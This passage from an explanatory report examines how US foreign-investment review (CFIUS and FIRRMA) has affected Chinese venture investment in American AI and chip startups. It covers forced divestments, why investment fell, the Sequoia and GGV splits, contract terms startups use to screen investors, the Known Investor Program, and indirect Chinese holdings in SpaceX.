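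Cofense, a cybersecurity company with government contracts, is closer to a typical venture case because the investment firm Pamplona Capital Management owned only a minority of it. CFIUS made Pamplona sell as well. Cleary Gottlieb describes Pamplona as backed by a Russian oligarch, so the source of a fund's money may be part of the reason CFIUS forces a minority investor to sell.

In early 2020, CFIUS forced Ekso Bionics, an American maker of robotic exoskeletons, to unwind a joint venture with several Chinese venture firms. This is the nearest public case involving such firms, although it concerned a shared business rather than a fund's stake in a startup.

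A Saudi case involves more similar technology. *U.S. Intervenes in Saudi-Backed AI Startup Deal Over Security* (Ronik, 2023) reports that the Biden administration made a venture firm backed by the oil company Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain Neuromorphics, an AI chip startup that Sam Altman had also backed. The sale reportedly followed a CFIUS review. There was no presidential order, so the public evidence consists of press reports, and Ronik's is brief and secondhand.

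The two most recent presidential orders against Chinese buyers did not involve venture funds. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter, an American video processing business. It was only the tenth such order, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring Chinese Company to Divest Interest* (2025). On January 2, 2026, Trump ordered HieFo, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in California, to sell chip assets that had belonged to the American company EMCORE. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer* (2026) reports that CFIUS had examined the HieFo deal as a non-notified transaction. Until it sells, HieFo must certify its compliance every week, and CFIUS can inspect its premises and reject a buyer, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership*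 (2026).

There is no public order against a Chinese venture fund's minority stake in an AI or chip startup. CFIUS cases are confidential, however, so the committee may have forced a fund to sell such a stake without the public knowing. The president must announce his decisions, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, but a fund may sell under pressure before its case reaches him. Catherine Pan-Giordano, a lawyer with Chinese clients, told AVCJ in 2019 that the government had ordered divestments after Chinese investors closed deals without clearance, but she named no companies.

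### Why investment fell

Beijing's capital controls are the main alternative to American policy as an explanation for the drop in Chinese venture investment in 2019. China tightened the controls around 2017, and Chinese direct investment in the US (stakes of at least 10 percent) fell from $46 billion in 2016 to less than $10 billion in 2019. Rhodium Group's *Vanishing Act* attributes the worldwide fall in Chinese investment mainly to China's own policies, and the deeper fall in the US partly to American ones. But Chinese venture investment in the US reached its record in 2018, when the controls were already in force, so they are unlikely to be the main reason it dropped the next year.

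The timing fits FIRRMA better. Investment by state-owned venture investors fell sharply from mid-2018, as Congress was finishing the bill, and Chinese investors generally avoided startups that would have required a filing under the pilot program. American startups raised almost as much money in 2019 as in 2018, so a general shortage of deals can't explain the fall in Chinese investment.

The drop in investment from 2018 to 2019 exaggerates the law's lasting effect. According to Dawn, investors hurried to complete deals before the law passed in August 2018. About $3 billion of that year's investment came in the first half, and some of it would probably have come later without the new law. The total for 2019 was still similar to those of 2015 to 2017.

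The 2019 decline also extended to industries that the pilot program hardly touched. Rhodium Group concluded that worsening relations had made investors more cautious generally, and that trouble in China's technology market had made it harder for some Chinese venture firms to raise money. Christian Davis, a lawyer at Akin Gump, told AVCJ that the "noise" around FIRRMA had deterred more people than the rules had. Some founders had begun to turn down Chinese money they could still legally accept.

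Tariffs probably added to the distrust, but they tax goods and don't stop a fund from buying shares. The pandemic ended the trips on which Chinese officials and investors met American founders, and it may explain the weak first half of 2020. But it can't explain much of the longer decline, since investment in 2020 as a whole was higher than in 2019.

The causes of the fall since 2021 are harder to separate. Lawyers who spoke to S&P Global blamed the risk that CFIUS would delay or block a deal, and one added that Beijing was encouraging investors to keep their money at home, especially for semiconductors. Chinese investment in Europe rose from $12.72 billion in 2021 to $14.75 billion in 2025, but two very large deals, for the asset manager Janus Henderson and the French drugmaker Ceva, appear to account for about $12 billion of the 2025 figure. Most of the bidders for Janus Henderson were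 not Chinese, so the rise may not show that the problem was specific to the United States.

In *Why Chinese FDI in the US Won't Rebound*, Meyer, Hanemann and colleagues (2026) expect US and Chinese restrictions on direct investment to persist. They note that Chinese regulators now treat some factory projects abroad as a way for Chinese technology to leak out.

### The Sequoia and GGV splits

In 2023, the American venture firms Sequoia Capital and GGV Capital announced that they would separate their large Chinese businesses from their US operations. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the US, but the political pressure on these two firms was mostly about American investment in China. The Wire China reported that year that the Biden administration was considering a system to monitor such investment. American venture and private equity firms had raised no new China-focused funds in 2022, so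 the business was already shrinking.

Sequoia announced its split in June 2023, citing the complexity of running a global firm, confusion over the shared brand and conflicts between startups that its branches backed. In July, a House committee questioned GGV about its investments in Chinese technology companies, and in August President Biden signed an order restricting some American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum computing. GGV announced its own split in September. Given this timing, political pressure over China is a likely cause of GGV's split. It is a plausible cause of Sequoia's, but Sequoia gave commercial reasons and announced its split before the order. Neither firm attributed its split to a CFIUS case.

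CFIUS may still have been a minor consideration, because Sequoia's Chinese branch also invested in American startups. The branch's nationality was hard to determine. Rhodium Group listed Sequoia Capital China as an American investor in China in 2019, but in 2021 counted it among the Chinese investors in Lyell, an American biotechnology company.

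## How do startups and US funds screen out Chinese capital, and what still gets through?

Founders began turning Chinese investors away within months of FIRRMA's passage, even when they could legally have taken the money.

### Why founders refuse

A January 2019 Reuters report has several examples. Volley Labs, a San Francisco company that used AI to build corporate training materials, accepted money from the Beijing company TAL Education Group in 2017 but declined offers from other Chinese investors in 2018. Its chief executive, Carson Kahn, said that "for optical reasons" it made no sense to take on more investors from a country with so many trade and intellectual property disputes with the US. Training software is unlikely to be a critical technology, so Volley could probably have taken the money without a CFIUS filing.

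According to Dawn, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist knew of at least ten deals that had fallen apart because they would have needed CFIUS approval. He wouldn't give his name for fear of bringing negative attention to his companies. Reid Whitten, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, had recently advised six companies to seek approval for investments. Only two chose to file, and the other four had abandoned their deals or were still deciding. These accounts don't show that CFIUS would have refused the deals.

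Founders were also guessing what the law covered. The working list of critical technologies included AI, robotics and data analytics, and Rhodium Group predicted that CFIUS could review up to three-quarters of Chinese venture investments. The final rules were narrower, so some founders may have turned down money to avoid a filing they didn't need to make.

In mid-2018, before Congress passed the law, Andreessen Horowitz was already warning startups that money from a China-backed investor would put them at risk of government scrutiny, according to an unnamed source in Financial Tribune's *China's Penetration of Silicon Valley Creates Risks for Startups*, another Reuters report.

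The most obvious drawback of a CFIUS review is delay, as the venture firm Contrary noted in about 2020. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, a 2026 analysis from the think tank CSIS, reports that some practitioners advise companies to allow five to six months for the whole process. When a deadline approaches without agreement on conditions, the parties often withdraw and refile their notice, which restarts the review timeline. About a quarter of the deals before CFIUS in 2024 were refilings.

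CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, about 70 percent of them in the first 30 or 45 days, according to the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). But those figures cover investors from every country, so they are little guide to a Chinese investor's chances of approval for a stake in a chip startup. A founder with other offers has no reason to risk a review with such an uncertain outcome.

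Legal work adds to the cost. Case Collins, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, says many startups can't work out whether export controls cover their technology and may have to hire a consultant. But the risk of a forced sale falls largely on the investor, who may have to give up its shares or rights while the company keeps the money, so Chinese money is less dangerous to a startup than the warnings suggest, unless the company has missed a mandatory filing.

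Government contracts are a stronger reason to refuse Chinese capital. Federal agencies that make small business research awards must check applicants for foreign risk, and a startup can lose contracts or funding if a hostile investor gains a foothold. Stevie Clien, who runs the venture firm Vol. 1 Ventures, warned other fund managers in Chief Investment Officer's *US Venture Capital Firms' China Investments Scrutinized by Congress* that their startups "will be unable to secure" grants, security clearances or contracts if the government can't easily trace the limited partners' money. Her warning is too strong as a general rule, since SpaceX became a major military contractor with Chinese investors among its owners. But the Pentagon may be less tolerant of a small company it can easily replace.

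A Chinese shareholder can also complicate a later funding round or sale, because CFIUS may examine an investment it never cleared years after the deal closed. Contrary, citing the news site Recode, quotes a frontier technology investor who assumed that his companies could never raise foreign money again.

### Questions and contract terms

In 2018, founders rarely asked venture firms where their money came from. The drone company Flirtey, which had taken money from the state-backed Danhua, told Reuters that it would support a rule requiring investors to disclose any government backing, according to The Quint. CFIUS can now demand the names of a fund's limited partners during a review, but founders still have to get them from the fund. Recode reported that some people in Silicon Valley had tried to identify every venture firm with mainly Chinese government money and had drawn up private blacklists.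 A blacklist is easy to use, but a fund will find it hard to correct a mistake on one. The Pentagon study's treatment of Hax shows how easily such a mistake can happen.

Contracts turn the founder's question into a promise. After FIRRMA, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) added CFIUS terms to its model documents, which many startups and investors use as a starting point. In Collins's summary, the terms work as follows:

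- The investor states that it is not a "foreign person".
- The startup states that it is not a TID US business.
- The startup promises not to give any foreign person more than 9.9 percent of the votes, or any of the rights that would bring a minority stake under CFIUS review.
- The investor promises to warn the startup before letting a foreign affiliate obtain such rights.

The ban on special rights matters more than the voting cap, because an investment of any size can be covered. Startups can therefore keep a foreign investor by removing its board seat and access to technical information.

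These promises don't bind CFIUS. If a startup wrongly states that it isn't a TID US business and the committee later makes a foreign investor sell, the investor may be able to recover its losses from the startup. Collins therefore suggests an alternative that favors the company, in which the parties investigate the CFIUS risk together and decide whether to file, but the startup makes no formal statement about its status. He also warns that the NVCA promises could make it harder to raise foreign money later, including from investors with no ties to China.

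An American fund can make the "not a foreign person" statement even if it has Chinese limited partners, as long as no foreign person controls it, so a startup that wants no Chinese money at all has to ask for more than this standard promise. Funds can also restrict what limited partners see. An ordinary business update contains no technical information, so Contrary overstated the danger in suggesting that many investors wouldn't accept terms under which "a single update email" could attract regulators.

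### The 2024 counterintelligence advice

In July 2024, US counterintelligence officials addressed startups directly in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*. It lists warning signs such as shell companies with no real purpose, money that passes through intermediaries, intrusive requests for data before an investment, and investing as a limited partner. It also notes that some limited partners are truly passive and that some of the listed practices are routine and legal.

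Startups are advised to find out who owns an investor, where its money comes from, and whether its home country's laws could force it to share data with the government. They should also decide what they are willing to disclose before negotiations begin, restrict access to their most valuable technology, and consider what they would lose if the investor pulled out.

The last point addresses a problem that CFIUS can do little about. Some American and European firms have alleged that Chinese investors offered them money, obtained proprietary data during due diligence, and then withdrew. In another case, a British firm began transferring technology to a Chinese buyer in return for part of the purchase price. The buyer then abandoned the takeover, leaving the firm facing bankruptcy. ODNI doesn't name these companies, so the accounts are hard to check. If they are accurate, a founder who turns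 down a Chinese investor at the end of negotiations may already have given away important data or technology.

### Removing Chinese investors: HeyGen

Screening out Chinese capital is harder for companies that already have Chinese shareholders. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated avatars and voices for videos, began in China in 2020 under the name Surreal and later moved its headquarters to Los Angeles. Its early money came from private Chinese venture firms, including ZhenFund and HongShan, the former Chinese branch of Sequoia. According to The Information, a technology news site, these ties put HeyGen at odds with US officials.

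In November 2023, HeyGen raised $5.6 million at a $75 million valuation in a round led by the American firm Conviction Partners. As part of the deal, Conviction's Sarah Guo was to take over HongShan's board seat. Pandaily's *HeyGen Is Deregistering Its Domestic Entity* describes this as one of HeyGen's measures to distance itself from its Chinese origins. The company was also dissolving its Chinese entity. In June 2024, it raised $60 million from Benchmark and other American investors at a $500 million valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Video Startup HeyGen Valued at $500 Million in Funding Round* (2024).

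The change on the board was not a buyout, and a shareholder that gives up its board seat can keep its shares and any profit on them. A full buyout requires a buyer to pay a price the shareholder will accept, which becomes expensive when a company's value rises almost sevenfold in seven months.

Cutting ties with China can also prompt objections from Beijing. Manus, a Chinese-founded AI agent company, dissolved its original Chinese entity, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new holding structure there and in the Cayman Islands. China still blocked a deal involving the company on security grounds. *The Manus Decision* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that such restructuring can leave a company exposed to regulators in both the US and China. HeyGen completed its large American funding round before that decision, so a founder attempting the same move now would also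 have to consider how China might react.

### The Known Investor Program

Since 2025, the US government has also given funds from allied countries a reason to limit their Chinese investors. President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of February 21, 2025, called for a fast track for investors from allies and partners who can show "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries, which include China. The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program that May and began a pilot with a small group of frequent filers. Investors in the program give CFIUS detailed information about themselves in advance, so it has less to check when they file a deal.

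In February 2026, the Treasury published draft criteria for comment. An investor would be ineligible if:

- an adversary government, or a company or person on any of several US sanctions, export control and military lists, holds more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director
- any other company based in an adversary country, or any individual national of one, holds more than 25 percent of it
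- any of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or mainly located there
- its headquarters or more than half of its employees are in adversary countries

Suppose a Japanese fund wants to join, and a Chinese city's investment company supplied 12 percent of the fund's money. If the "interest" in the draft includes a limited partner's share of the money, the fund would be ineligible until it brought that share down to 10 percent. A private Chinese company with 20 percent would not disqualify it. Three unrelated private companies with 15 percent each apparently wouldn't either, because the 25 percent limit applies to each holder.

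The draft questionnaire would still ask a fund that passed the ownership test to list every holder of more than 5 percent, the members of any limited partner advisory committee, frequent co-investors, and investments in adversary countries. A fund with a small Chinese limited partner could therefore qualify but still find it simpler to drop that investor than to answer questions about it.

The program will probably have little direct effect on startups. To join, an investor must have filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months, which rules out most venture funds. Funds under American control can't join because the program is only for foreign persons. CSIS reports that some investors doubted whether faster treatment would justify the extra disclosure. CFIUS would still have to assess the American company in each deal, and joining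 doesn't guarantee any outcome. CFIUS says on its website that the program won't change its jurisdiction.

The program had not formally begun by September 2026. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the US planned to introduce it in 2027. The ownership limits are still proposals, but a fund raising money now for the next decade has reason to consider them.

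### What still gets through

Chinese firms can still invest directly in startups whose technology CFIUS doesn't treat as critical. In *AI Startups Raising Money From China Are Taking a Risk*, Palazzolo describes partners at the private venture firms HongShan, Source Code Capital and ZhenFund traveling around the US and quietly taking minority stakes in AI startups. Her colleague Juro Osawa had found about ten previously unreported examples, including stakes in HeyGen and the video company Opus Clip.

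Indirect holdings are harder to trace. A founder who checked only Amino Capital in 2018 would have found a Palo Alto firm, but not the Hangzhou city government behind its investor Westlake. Financial Tribune reported that such chains of investors could make it "all but impossible" to know the source of the money.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is the best documented case of a company that tried to limit Chinese money and still received it. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, testified in a Delaware lawsuit that it had no formal policy on investors from adversary countries. But ProPublica reported in 2025 that he asked fund managers to avoid Chinese and Russian ownership because it could make government contracts harder to win. Iqbaljit Kahlon, whose firm Tomales Bay Capital pooled investors' money to buy SpaceX shares, testified that SpaceX found Chinese money acceptable if it came through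 the Cayman Islands or another offshore center. He said some Chinese investors also held shares directly.

In June 2021, Kahlon told an associate that he wanted "no one from mainland China" in a new SpaceX investment. By November, he was raising money from a Shanghai company and promising it quarterly business updates, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its finance chief. The company sent $50 million, but after the deal became public, SpaceX had it canceled. Warren and Kim, in *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX*, identify the investor as LEO Group and quote SpaceX's reason as "discomfort with public disclosure of the Chinese stake". That suggests publicity troubled SpaceX at least as much as the investor's nationality.

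An investor list that a court unsealed in 2026 shows the scale of the indirect holdings. From 2018 to 2021, at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia had stakes of $800,000 to $40 million in Tomales Bay's funds, according to ProPublica. They appeared to be wealthy businesspeople or their children. One entity belonged to David Su, a co-founder of the Beijing venture firm MPCi, which has also backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX. MPCi said that Su is a citizen and resident of Singapore and received no private information about SpaceX. ProPublica found no evidence that he acted improperly. SpaceX barred investors from mainland China and Hong Kong from buying shares in its initial public offering in June 2026.

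### Does passive money matter?

In the Cipher Brief opinion article *Why Chinese and Russian Money Still Moves Freely Through Western Private Funds* (2026), Dawson Law, a former adviser in the Treasury's sanctions office, argues that the government leaves private funds too open to money from rival states. He begins with the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov. In 2017, the Chicago firm IPI Partners accepted a $50 million commitment from a British Virgin Islands company that belonged to Kerimov's Delaware trust. The Treasury sanctioned Kerimov in 2018, but the fund kept his money for four more years. The Treasury fined IPI $11.5 million in 2025, and fined the Silicon Valley firm GVA Capital $216 million for managing money from the same trust.

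No US anti-money-laundering rule had required either firm to check where the money came from. But IPI's executives had met Kerimov to discuss the investment, so they knew whose money they were taking. The case is therefore better evidence that the government couldn't identify investors in private funds than that fund managers couldn't. It also concerns Russian money and a sanctions violation, whereas most Chinese investors are not under sanctions.

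The FBI has warned that the Chinese government "routinely conceals its ownership or control of investment funds". ACDC, an anti-corruption group, cited the warning when it supported a Treasury proposal to make investment advisers run anti-money-laundering checks. The Treasury adopted the rule in August 2024, but later postponed its start from January 2026 to January 2028. The checks would help the government trace money, but they wouldn't ban Chinese limited partners.

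The main counterargument is that a limited partner without special rights learns very little. Tomales Bay's lawyer said its investors were passive and had received only fund financials, including quarterly valuations. He added that most, if not all, were not citizens of China, Russia or any other adversary country, and that some with addresses in those countries lived elsewhere. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the key question is whether investors got private information about SpaceX's technology or strategy.

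The reply is persuasive when the fund keeps to those limits, but outsiders can rarely check whether it does. Kahlon's offer to the Shanghai company went well beyond fund financials. SpaceX canceled the deal, and the offer became public only because of a lawsuit. The danger therefore depends more on what a fund tells its investors than on how much Chinese money it holds. A ban on all Chinese limited partners would exclude many who learn nothing useful.

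### The cost to startups

There is little evidence of what American startups lost. Peter Kuo, whose firm Silicon Valley Global introduced Chinese investors to startups, told Reuters that none of these investors put money into the companies he offered in 2018. He said CFIUS had "hampered a lot of startups", most of them American. But Kuo earned his living from such deals, and his experience was not typical, since 2018 was a record year for Chinese venture investment overall.

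Chinese investment was a small share of startup funding. Investors worldwide put more than $84 billion into American startups in the first three quarters of 2018, while Rhodium's early estimate of Chinese investment for the whole year was $3 billion. Losing that money could still matter to a startup that needed a Chinese partner. Kahn acknowledged that refusing Chinese investors might make it harder for Volley to expand abroad.

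To measure FIRRMA's effect, researchers would have to compare startups that had relied on Chinese investors with similar ones that hadn't, before and after 2018. They would have to look at access to markets and suppliers as well as later funding, patents and survival. Interviews with founders and brokers can't separate the law's effects from those of tariffs and worsening relations with China.
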